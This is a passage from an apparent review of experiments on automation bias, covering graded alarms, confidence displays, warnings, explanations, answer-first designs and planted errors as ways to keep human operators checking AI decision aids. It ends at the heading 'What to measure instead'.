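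*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) reports a larger test, run in Berlin, in which 60 people operated a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals, which required subtraction and typing, while an alarm system inspected a container of finished product every eight seconds. Participants could "repair" a container they believed to be faulty. Half of them had a two-state alarm, green or red. The other half had a graded alarm that alerted equally often but showed most of its alerts in amber, with the words "molecular weight is possibly too high". For every 100 containers, the graded alarm gave 52 amber alerts and 16 red ones. Fourteen of the red alerts were true.

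Some participants in each group could also open a picture of the container and count the marks on it, which settled the matter.

| Response to an alert | Two-state alarm | Graded, red | Graded, amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No raw data** | | | |
| Repaired | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| **Raw data available** | | | |
| Repaired without checking | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Checked | 92% | 37% | 92% |

People used the graded alarm roughly as its designers would want. When they had no raw data to check, they obeyed red alerts and ignored most amber ones, and they made fewer wrong decisions than people with the two-state alarm. When they had raw data, they checked amber alerts and usually acted on red ones without checking. Wrong decisions were then equally rare with both alarms, because nearly everyone with the two-state alarm checked nearly everything.

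Participants with the graded alarm also got more orders right, whether or not they could check. Wiczorek and Manzey add that the option to check slowed the ordering task only for people with the two-state alarm, but their statistics give this claim little support because the test for such a difference was far from significant. There is stronger evidence for the graded alarm's general advantage in the ordering task.

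### Why the results are mixed

Graded alerts have not helped in every comparison. Wickens and Colcombe found that a third alert level did not help the student pilots they tested. Colcombe also found that graded alerts did not offset the harm that a lower alert threshold did to people's other tasks. Wiczorek and Manzey question whether the pilots' display tested the idea, because its levels showed how close two aircraft would come. If the aid is certain that an aircraft will pass at three and a half miles, its amber alert tells the pilot that the danger is moderate, but not how likely the aid is to be wrong.

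The benefit of graded alerts also depends on how easily people can check the raw data. If checking is quick and conclusive, people can correct a crude alarm themselves, and grading only saves them time. It should save more time when checking is more burdensome. But in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey made checking more burdensome and found no advantage for graded alarms over two-state ones. This result is hard to reconcile with the theory, and nobody seems to have explained it well.

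The choice of two-state alarm complicates comparisons with graded alarms. The Berlin researchers later gave students one of four alarms in the same simulated plant, without raw data. One was a lenient two-state alarm whose alerts were true 43% of the time. Two graded alarms divided the same alerts into two or three strengths, plus a green level. The fourth was a two-state alarm with a stricter threshold, whose alerts were true 69% of the time.

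The students with the strict alarm overlooked the fewest faulty containers. Their alarm missed more faulty containers than the other alarms did, but they acted whenever it sounded, while students with the lenient alarm did not act on many of its correct alerts. All the students with the strict alarm had identical results, so they had evidently stopped making their own decisions. Among the other groups, students with the four-level alarm told good containers from faulty ones significantly better than those with the lenient alarm did, but students with the three-level alarm did not.

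The scoring explains much of this. A needless repair and an overlooked fault each lost two points, so repairing was the better choice only if the alert was more likely true than false. The strict alarm's alerts met that condition, but the lenient alarm's did not. In the hospital example, where a miss does ten times the harm of a false alarm, a strict two-state alarm would be harder to justify.

Many students also simplified the four-level alarm. Ten of the 14 who used it ignored most of its weakest alerts, and about half treated the second-strongest level like the strongest. Even so, *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, reports fewer wrong decisions with four levels than with three or two. An extra level may help mainly by letting people set a better cutoff between the alerts they act on and those they ignore.

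### Which figures to disclose

A colour shows that one alert is stronger than another, but not how often either is right. Designers can also disclose how often each alert is right, using any of several figures.

Overall reliability is the same for every case, so a clinician who knows that a tool is 90% reliable still can't tell which tenth of its outputs to doubt. The false-alarm rate is also the same for every case, and it describes only one kind of error. The tool's confidence, however, varies from case to case. It might put the probability of a haemorrhage at 95% for one scan and 40% for the next, and the clinician can use the difference to decide which to read first. Predictive values are more specific than overall reliability but less specific than confidence in a single case, since they give one probability for all alerts and another for all cases without an alert.

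*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) reports an experiment at the University of Michigan that compared several of these figures. Sixty participants had to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair with a joystick and report any person who appeared in photos from simulated drones. They could see only one task's display at a time. An aid called out "Danger" when it detected a person, and participants could accept the alert or switch displays to check. Each participant used a 74% reliable aid and a 90% reliable one.

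One group knew the aid's overall reliability. Another knew its predictive values, which for the less reliable aid were 54% when it gave an alert and 92% when it did not. The last group knew its hit rate (87%) and the share of empty photo sets on which it correctly gave no alert (69%). In the table, reliance is the share of trials without an alert on which participants neither looked at the photos nor reported anyone.

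| Figures disclosed | Reliance, 74% reliable aid | Reliance, 90% reliable aid | Total score, 74% reliable aid | Total score, 90% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 47% | 80% | 10.58 | 12.15 |
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 10.97 | 12.22 |
| Hit and correct-silence rates | 38% | 60% | 9.93 | 11.38 |

Participants who knew the predictive values relied most on the aid's silence. Those who knew the hit and correct-silence rates relied on it least and scored worst. Working out the predictive values from those rates takes Bayes' rule and the base rate, and the researchers had not told participants the base rate. Vendors of medical tests and tools usually quote the hit and correct-silence rates, which they call sensitivity and specificity.

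The gains came from the joystick task. All three groups were about equally accurate at finding people in the photos, and the figures made no significant difference to how often they obeyed an alert without looking. (Some participants said that tracking the circle was boring and that they preferred looking at photos.)

Du and colleagues treat the negative predictive value, the share of the aid's silences that are correct, as the ideal reliance rate. By that standard, someone whose aid is right about 92% of silences should check the other 8%, but nobody knows in advance which ones those are. If every check takes the same effort, the best policy is to check after every silence or after none, so scores are a better measure of whether the information helped than how close the 84% reliance rate came to 92%. Showing people the predictive values did not clearly raise scores more than showing them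 overall reliability. It probably would if threats were much rarer than the 30% in these trials, because correct silences would then make up nearly all of the overall figure.

Disclosing the false-alarm rate alone seems to do less. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people looked for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. The aid was always 83% reliable, but it flagged 12% of the empty images in one block and 24% in another, where it missed correspondingly fewer mines. Half of the participants learned the false-alarm rate before each block.

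Informed participants trusted the aid more. They also kept roughly the same threshold for reporting a mine in both blocks, while uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid raised more false alarms. But informed participants were no better at telling mines from other objects. The aid did little to help either group. After some practice, participants judged 84% of images correctly on their own, compared with 81% and 82% with the aid.

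The wording of the disclosure was also misleading. The script told participants to expect a false alarm on 24% (or 12%) "of the trials", but the figure applied only to the half of the images that had no mine. If researchers can make this mistake about what a percentage refers to, users of a commercial product are likely to make it too.

The best evidence for showing an aid's confidence in each case comes from a study of pilots. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had two groups of 15 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other also saw continual updates on the aid's confidence.

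Pilots who received confidence updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and judged the aid's accuracy more correctly. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which pilots in the earlier icing experiment had often failed to do. A pilot who knows that the aid is unsure has a reason to treat the first response as a trial. Both groups had an aid, though, so the experiment can't show whether an aid with confidence updates is better than no aid.

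### Warning people that the AI can be wrong

A general warning is much easier to add than a confidence display, and many AI products already carry one. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested such warnings at the University of Deusto in Spain. Participants sorted pictures of tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light, which supposedly showed whether a patient had a disease. A simulated AI labelled each of the 60 samples and got 10 wrong, always those with one particular mix of colours, such as 60% dark and 40% light. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without the AI.

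Vicente and Matute's first experiment split 175 students into three groups. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and the third read nothing about its accuracy. On the samples that the AI got wrong, they made errors 13%, 20% and 29% of the time respectively. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising errors rather than accuracy. The "20% wrong" group did make fewer errors than the "80% correct" group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the aided phase.

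A second experiment, with 198 people, used a general message that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. Errors on the affected samples fell from about 30% to 17%. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group that worked without AI.

| Errors on the samples the AI got wrong | AI on | AI switched off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
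| No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

This time the warning made no significant difference while participants had the AI. It may have helped afterwards, when everyone worked without AI. People who had read the warning then did not differ significantly from those who had never had AI, while people who had not read it still made more errors. The AI helped somewhat with other difficult samples, but over all 60 samples, participants with AI still made nearly four errors on average, compared with about two for those without it.

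In the third experiment, more than 80% of each aided group said they had noticed the AI making mistakes. Those participants estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%, but still accepted many of its wrong labels. A warning that the AI can be wrong makes people more suspicious of its recommendations in general but doesn't help them find the bad ones.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with nearly 20,000 participants, describes a hiring experiment in which people who knew that the AI might be wrong checked its recommendations more thoroughly. Thorough checking was associated with better decisions. Stressing participants' responsibility for the outcome had no significant effect.

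### Why explanations can increase over-reliance

Much of the research in Romeo and Conti's review found that explaining each recommendation did not help people tell which ones to doubt, and sometimes made it harder. Explanations seem as if they should help, because a clinician who sees that the tool based its answer on a calcium deposit can dismiss the alert.

People may take the existence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, without using its content to look for mistakes. Complicated explanations also add to the operator's load just when the operator needs spare attention to find an error. Cutting them down doesn't solve the problem, since in a study of 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, explanations with little information were especially misleading when the AI was wrong.

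Explanations can also direct attention to the wrong place. In a study of 92 radiologists reading mammograms, heatmaps that highlighted suspicious areas improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the heatmaps tended to increase over-diagnosis, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. The differences between groups were not significant overall. Heatmaps also can't help when an alerting tool misses a lesion, because the tool then has nothing to highlight.

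Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to trace people's thought processes. They asked 200 people online whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers had altered the AI's input data so that the AI was right only half the time.

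Participants who received explanations found the AI more transparent. People who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with more switches from a right answer to a wrong one. After controlling for those attitudes, perceived transparency was associated with fewer such switches. The association through the two attitudes was stronger, so people who found the AI more transparent abandoned more right answers overall. They also corrected more wrong ones, which suggests that they simply followed the AI more often.

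This account is plausible, but the experiment only partly tests it. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations but measured attitudes with a questionnaire after the task, so someone who had followed the AI all along might well have decided afterwards that it must be competent. The correlation between explanations and switches to wrong answers was only about 0.1, which could easily be chance in a sample this size. The task also had low stakes and used an aid that was right half the time, which few employers would knowingly deploy.

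Romeo and Conti also report an exception. In experiments with 731 people solving mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance under some conditions, and the researchers argued that people find an easy explanation most worthwhile when the task is hard. This fits the earlier reasoning about when to check. An explanation helps if it makes checking faster, such as by showing a clinician the exact spot to look at. If verifying the explanation takes as long as reading the whole scan, a busy clinician will skip the check and may be left only with the impression that the tool's output was justified.

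It is hard to judge from the review how often explanations do harm. The review selected studies on automation bias or over-reliance, and researchers who look for a problem are more likely to publish when they find it.

### Displayed confidence has to be calibrated

Every design in this section depends on the aid's figures or colours being true to its record. An aid is calibrated if, among all the cases in which it displays a given confidence, it is right that share of the time. Writing q for the displayed confidence,

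P(aid is right | it displays q) = q

If a tool marks 200 scans as "75% likely" to show a haemorrhage, about 150 of those patients should have one. If only 80 do, the tool is overconfident, and clinicians who trust its percentages will check its results too little.

In the laboratory, researchers can make the figures correct. Du and colleagues calculated theirs from the trials that participants were about to see, and Wiczorek and Manzey's participants had 60 practice trials, with a sound after every wrong decision, to learn what amber meant. A hospital has neither advantage, and its tool may also have come from somewhere with a different base rate. In a test collection where a tenth of the scans show a haemorrhage, the red mark would be right 97% of the time, and a vendor could honestly print that figure beside every red mark. At the hospital, only 75% of red marks are right, but clinicians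 who saw the printed figure would have what seemed to them a good reason to stop checking.

Confidence scores that are calibrated on average can still mislead for particular kinds of case. The AI in the Deusto experiments classified 83% of samples correctly, so it could have displayed "83% sure" on every sample and been perfectly calibrated overall, even though it was always wrong on one mix of colours. A hospital therefore needs to compare confidence with results separately for different scanners, patient groups and kinds of bleed, where it has enough cases to do so.

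A calibrated confidence figure can also be useless. If 1% of patients have a haemorrhage, a tool that displays "1%" for every scan is calibrated, but it doesn't help a clinician choose which scans to read. To be useful, the displayed confidence has to differ between cases as well as match the outcomes.

Checking the red and amber marks is fairly simple, because clinicians open those scans anyway and the hospital can count the haemorrhages they find. To check the unmarked scans, the hospital has to pay people to read a sample that will contain almost no haemorrhages, and repeat this whenever the software, scanners or patient population changes.

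## Making operators check for themselves

A calibrated confidence figure helps only if clinicians read it and then open the scans for which it is low. Designers can instead change the procedure so that operators have to examine the raw data, or at least think about the case, before they accept the aid's answer. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. In the simplest version, operators give their own answer before they see the aid's. A clinician who has already read a scan can compare the tool's answer with their own, whereas one who sees the tool's answer first may only look for reasons to agree.

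### Thinking before seeing the answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

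With one forcing design, people answered alone and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. With another, the AI's suggestion took 30 seconds to appear, and with the third it appeared only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and an explanation at once, and some had no AI. (Each person tried two of these arrangements.)

| Found the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI's answer shown at once | Forcing designs |
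|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

On the meals the AI got wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers. But people using them still followed the wrong suggestion 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw it immediately, and people with no AI did much better than either group. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other.

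Forcing did not improve accuracy across all the meals. The averages suggest that it lowered accuracy when the AI was right. In those cases, people with forcing designs found the ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the answer at once. If those rates held elsewhere, forcing would raise accuracy only with an AI that was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. This estimate is rough, and catching one dangerous error may be worth several ordinary mistakes. But with a more accurate aid, there are fewer errors to catch, and the operator still has to make the extra effort on every case.

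When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. They also found the forcing designs more complex. Their dislike was mild on average. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, they gave the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 and the immediate answers 3.78, which was not a significant difference. But the study took only about 15 minutes, and a clinician would face the delay on every scan. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes how David and colleagues at Radboud University analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. A hospital that chose its tools by user ratings would probably not choose designs that require more thought from its staff.

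Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy demanding thought with people who don't. On the meals the AI got wrong, forcing raised the share of perfect replacements from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy demanding thought, but only from 3% to 6% (not a significant change) among the others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites this result as a reason to adapt AI support to each person. The difference between the groups is less clear than this result suggests, because both improved about equally at finding the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. Oddly, the people who enjoy demanding thought were the ones who liked the forcing designs less than the immediate answers.

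### Physicians and an AI that gets steadily worse

The meal AI was equally unreliable throughout. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether answering first helps people notice that an aid has started to fail (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). Their 48 participants were 11 experienced physicians, 19 residents and 18 final-year medical students.

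Each participant listened through headphones to 40 recordings of heart sounds, with a moving picture of the sound on the screen, and classified each as normal or abnormal. Half were abnormal. The participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had set its recommendations. The AI was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

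Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence in it, and only then saw the recommendation. They could replay the recording before giving a final answer.

| | First ten recordings | Last ten recordings |
|---|---|---|
| AI's recommendations correct | 90% | 0% |
| Participants' final answers correct | 81% | 58% |
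| Confidence in their final answers (1 to 5) | 3.39 | 3.04 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.03 |

In the first block, participants would have scored higher by copying the AI. In the other three, they scored higher than the AI but lower than the answer-first group had scored before seeing the AI's recommendations.

Answering first made no difference overall. In the last block, participants who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI's recommendation first. That gap alone could be chance, because individual scores varied widely and each group had only 24 people. However, the difference in how the two groups changed over the four blocks was statistically significant, and nothing in the results suggests that requiring people to answer first helped.

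The unaided first answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, so people in the answer-first group had better answers and gave them up. When there are only two possible answers, an AI that is always wrong disagrees with people only when they are right. Anyone who switched to the AI's answer in the last block therefore exchanged a right answer for a wrong one.

Half of the 40 recommendations were wrong. Yet when asked an open question afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%), three in each group, reported that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline.

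Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants blamed themselves. In the answer-first group, participants' confidence in their own unaided answers fell before their trust in the AI did, although those answers were as good as before. Participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate, so they may have concluded from each disagreement that the mistake was theirs.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. If a physician classifies three quarters of recordings correctly without help, the physician and the AI would disagree on about three recordings in ten in the first block and seven or eight in ten in the last block. The increase is large, but a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong, and participants received no feedback that could have settled it. Schlicker and colleagues describe their explanation as tentative.

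The study has several other limits. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. The last block combined an AI that was always wrong with mismatched sound and pictures, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Real malfunctions are usually subtler than a fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases. Participants also had no patient to examine and no other clinical information. On the other hand, they worked in a quiet room with nothing else to do, so oversight on a ward could well be worse.

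Schlicker and colleagues think answering first may still be worthwhile because it could preserve physicians' diagnostic skills, but their trial did not test this.

### Why forcing helps in some tasks and not others

The contrast may be partly due to how easily people can check the AI's answer. Forcing them to check helps most when checking can settle the question. A person looking at a photograph of a meal can see that the AI left a bowl of rice off its list. A physician who hears a faint murmur and then reads the AI's result of "normal" can replay the recording, but may be no surer the second time.

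The results of *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) also fit this explanation. Participants received an AI's solution with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial one that left them to work out the rest. The partial explanations reduced over-reliance in two experiments, with 264 and 210 people. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar, and a careful person can check the answer to either.

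Forcing questions for AI-written plans have given unclear results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had 214 people judge whether an AI's plan and draft were ready to use for tasks such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, and a third did both. The control group only clicked "Proceed".

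People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who imagined a failure accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. In interviews with 12 other people, both kinds of question prompted participants to return to source material they had skipped. Some found the question about failure tiring, and one said it interrupted their thinking.

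A second analysis in the same study, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, gives the opposite result. In it, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of judging a plan correctly. Faulty plans also appear easier to judge than sound ones in the adjusted analysis, but harder in the raw figures. A reversed sign would explain both conflicts, because the model would then be predicting wrong judgements instead of right ones, but the paper describes the two analyses as consistent. Unless someone resolves this, the study is weak evidence on whether looking for assumptions helps.

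Forcing operators to check for themselves can also do harm. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give to language models, notes that some research has found forcing makes automation bias worse. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can use up scarce time, become a formality, or make people more attached to a wrong first answer.

Operators' attachment to their first answer is especially dangerous when the aid agrees with it. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when these matched their own judgement. Agreement is usually a good sign, but if a faint bleed is hard to see, the clinician and the tool can both miss it, and a clinician who has written "no haemorrhage" then has little reason to look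 again. Answering first can expose an error only when the operator and the aid disagree.

### When the aid's marks should appear

A designer who wants readers to search an image before seeing the aid's marks must decide whether to then show the marks to everyone or only to those who ask. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared both options with showing the marks from the start. Two groups of 20 people at the University of Warwick, none of them trained in radiology, searched 1,000 mammograms under each arrangement. Kunar had digitally added a cancer to 100 of the images. On those 100, the aid marked the cancer in 60, marked the wrong place in 20, and marked nothing in 20. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images.

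In the first experiment, people either saw the marks at once or answered alone and could then ask for them. When they had to ask, they did so on only 34% of images, and no more often when there was a cancer than when there wasn't. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared at once, largely because they often didn't see marks that would have helped. But they raised fewer false alarms, at 17% compared with 30%. The on-request design therefore worked partly by showing people the marks less often.

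(Two earlier studies found benefits from marks on request. Kunar points out that cancers were common in one of them, and that participants in the other earned points for good searching, which may have encouraged them to use the aid.)

In the second experiment, everyone gave a first answer before seeing the marks. People missed 21% of cancers this way, compared with 29% when the marks appeared from the start, and false alarms did not differ significantly. Kunar recommends that all clinics show the marks only after a first answer, and says US regulators require that order for this kind of aid.

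The gain came from images on which the aid had marked the wrong place. The expected explanation is that people had searched these images properly before the mark could distract them, but the scoring leaves another possibility. Participants only had to say whether a cancer was present, not where it was, so someone who missed the cancer, then saw a mark on healthy tissue and changed their answer to "present" would count as having found it. Kunar acknowledges this problem, and the response times make it more worrying. People took about 1.3 seconds over their first answer and only half a second over the second, so they hardly searched the image again. The false alarms count against this explanation, though, because people who simply accepted late marks should also have reported cancer on more of the healthy images.

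Showing the marks later also led people to miss more of the cancers that the aid marked correctly (11%, compared with 6% when the marks appeared at once). They had apparently already decided that the image was healthy and kept to that decision. These extra misses would matter more with a better aid. Kunar's aid marked only 60 of 100 cancers correctly. If an aid marked 95, the extra misses among those could easily outweigh any gain on the other five.

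Readers may also search less carefully if they know an aid will mark the image afterward. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people covered less of the image on their first look when marks were to follow than when they had no aid. Kunar considers the lower miss rate in the second experiment evidence against this worry. But neither of Kunar's experiments included people working without an aid, so they can't show whether knowing that marks would follow made the first look less careful.

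### Second people, reminders and responsibility

An employer can add another person or tell operators to check, instead of changing when the aid gives alerts. Skitka tested both measures in a second flight-simulation experiment with 144 students, who worked as 48 pairs and 48 individuals. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

In each pair, the pilot tracked the target and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. Skitka also gave the students one of three kinds of training. Some learned that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges, some learned that they had to, and the rest learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

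Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Neither the second person, the training nor the word "Verify" made a significant difference. If two people each missed 31% of such events independently, they would both miss only about 10%, so the misses within a pair were evidently not independent. Skitka cites earlier research in which people watching for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone, because each made less effort when others shared the job.

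Only training affected how many of the six wrong directives students followed.

| Training | Wrong directives followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| Students can check directives | 3.84 |
| Students must check directives | 3.31 |
| Explanation of both kinds of error | 2.59 |

Explaining the errors reduced commission errors by about a third, though these students still followed more than two of the six wrong directives. It did not reduce omission errors. That makes sense, because a student can guard against a wrong directive by glancing at a gauge when the directive appears, but has to watch the gauges constantly to notice an event that the aid doesn't announce.

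The word "Verify" had a similar weakness because it appeared only when the aid gave a directive. It also appeared beside every directive, right or wrong, so it gave students no reason to check one more carefully than another.

A second person may help more when they have to give their own opinion. Kunar describes earlier experiments in which two people reading the same mammogram missed fewer cancers than one, whether they worked in the same room or separately. Breast screening programmes in some countries already use two readers, which takes roughly twice the staff.

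If AI takes over the first reading, the second reader becomes the check on the AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers were better at overturning wrong first readings from an AI than from a person, with about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the AI wrongly flagged more healthy women at the chosen threshold and the readers' greater scepticism didn't make up for the extra errors.

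Employers can also try to make operators feel responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that seem to influence the strength of automation bias. However, in a simulator study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them.

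The second result is a correlation that the researchers looked for afterwards. Careful pilots may both check more and feel more responsible, in which case telling careless pilots that they are responsible would not make them careful. The hiring experiment in Romeo and Conti's review also found no significant effect from stressing responsibility. These studies don't settle whether accountability works when it has real consequences, such as a colleague reviewing every error an operator accepts. Such consequences are hard to reproduce in a simulator.

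Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots sometimes remembered seeing cues that had not been there but would have fitted their decision. Employers therefore can't rely on asking operators afterwards whether they checked.

### Letting operators meet the aid's errors

People are bad at finding things they rarely see. Kunar describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target that was present 50%, 10% or 1% of the time. They missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets respectively. When targets were rare, people in such experiments stopped searching sooner and wanted more evidence before reporting one. An operator overseeing a good aid is in much the same position, because errors become rarer as aids improve.

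One remedy is to let operators practise on failures before they start work. The training that worked best for Skitka's students only described the errors, and staged failures might teach more. But encountering errors is not enough. Schlicker's participants received 20 wrong recommendations in 40 cases, and most did not report a decline. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, most people noticed that the AI made mistakes and still accepted many of them. Trainees probably need to learn immediately afterwards which errors they missed and what would have revealed them, though none of these studies tested this.

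Operators may also stay more alert if an aid's reliability varies. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites earlier research in which complacency was stronger when reliability stayed constant. Variation can help only if operators notice it, and Schlicker's participants mostly did not. Nobody should deliberately make a medical aid worse to keep clinicians alert, because any added errors that clinicians missed would reach patients.

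Conklin and colleagues propose compulsory reviews instead. Their design is for submarine crews, who handle alerts about the boat's computer network alongside their other duties. When the crew are busy, the system would deal with more of the minor alerts itself. Conklin and colleagues recognise that this could teach the crew to approve whatever remains without thinking, so they require the system to send some cases to a person at regular intervals and to record every case it hid so that someone can inspect the decision later.

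Conklin and colleagues have proposed this but not tested it on a crew. They expect the compulsory reviews to give the crew a more varied experience of the system's reliability. But reviews don't change how often the system errs. If 1% of an aid's decisions are wrong, an operator who reviews 100 at random has a 37% chance of seeing no errors, and may end up more convinced that checking is pointless. The reviews are still useful for finding errors in cases that nobody would otherwise see.

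Planted errors give operators much more practice. Suppose a clinician reviews 10,000 scan reports written by an AI, 100 of which contain a serious error. If Wolfe's miss rates apply, the clinician would miss 30 of the errors. Adding 1,000 reports with planted errors would raise the share of faulty reports from 1% to 10%, and the clinician would then miss only 16 of the real ones. The clinician would read about 71 extra reports for each additional error caught, which seems worthwhile if a serious error can kill a patient.

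But the calculation leaves out false alarms. When errors seem more common, people need less evidence to flag one, so the clinician would also "correct" more reports that were right. With 9,900 sound reports, each percentage-point increase in the false alarm rate adds 99 unnecessary corrections. Wolfe's figures also come from a laboratory search task, and a trained clinician who reads reports every day may respond differently to planted ones.

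Planting cases in real work is feasible. Kunar describes studies by Evans and colleagues, who slipped a mammogram known to contain a cancer into ordinary clinical reading. Trained readers missed it 30% of the time. But those studies measured how often readers miss rare cancers, not whether planted cases make readers more careful. The experiment with coding agents doesn't show this either, because each tester saw only one planted command.

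Planted errors could also make operators trust an aid less than they should. The clinician in the example would find ten times as many faulty reports as the AI really produces. If the hospital did not explain which ones it had planted, the clinician might reasonably conclude that the AI was hardly worth using. Planted false alarms would also slow responses to real alerts, while planted misses would draw attention away from other tasks. A hospital should therefore plant the kind of error it most needs people to catch and, as soon as they respond, tell them it was planted.

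The timing of planted errors matters as much as their number. One that takes up a few minutes on a quiet afternoon could delay treatment for a bleeding patient on a busy night. Planted errors also have to be harmless if the operator acts on them, which is easier to arrange for a computer command than for an alert that summons a surgical team. And if staff know that some emergencies are tests, someone may eventually mistake a real one for a test. That risk is smallest when operators are checking finished reports and greatest with alerts that require immediate action.

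## Measuring oversight, and what European law requires

Planted errors also help an employer measure oversight, because somebody already knows which of the aid's answers are wrong, which is rarely the case in ordinary work. Most organisations have only a log of how often operators agreed with the aid or overrode it, and perhaps a survey of how much they trust it.

### Agreement, overrides and trust

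The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an audit of Viogén, an algorithm that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. Officers followed the algorithm's recommendations in 95% of cases, which the EDPS treats as a reason to ask whether they were judging for themselves. The question is fair, but the 95% figure can't settle it, because careful officers would also usually agree with an accurate algorithm. The 97% approval rate for coding agents' requests has the same weakness.

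Override rates are no better, as the medication alerts showed, and they also don't indicate whether the operator improves on the aid. Suppose three clinicians each review the same 1,000 yes-or-no results from a haemorrhage tool, 950 of them correct, and each clinician overrides 87 results.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B | Clinician C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results overridden | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| Tool's errors caught, of 50 | 45 | 30 | 4 |
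| Correct results overturned, of 950 | 42 | 57 | 83 |
| Right in the end, of 1,000 | 953 | 923 | 871 |

Clinician A slightly improves on the tool's results, and clinician C's overrides are no better than random. Even though clinician B catches 60% of the tool's errors, B also overturns 57 correct results, so the hospital ends up with 27 more wrong answers than if it had used the tool alone. If B would get 880 scans right without the tool, then B does better with the tool than without it, but the tool alone does better still.

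Asking operators how much they trust the aid doesn't help much either. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people compared pairs of faces with help from a simulated recognition system. Those who said they trusted the system gained more accuracy from it, but they also seemed more likely to accept its mistakes. A high trust score could therefore mean that an operator uses a good aid well or has stopped checking it.

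### What to measure instead

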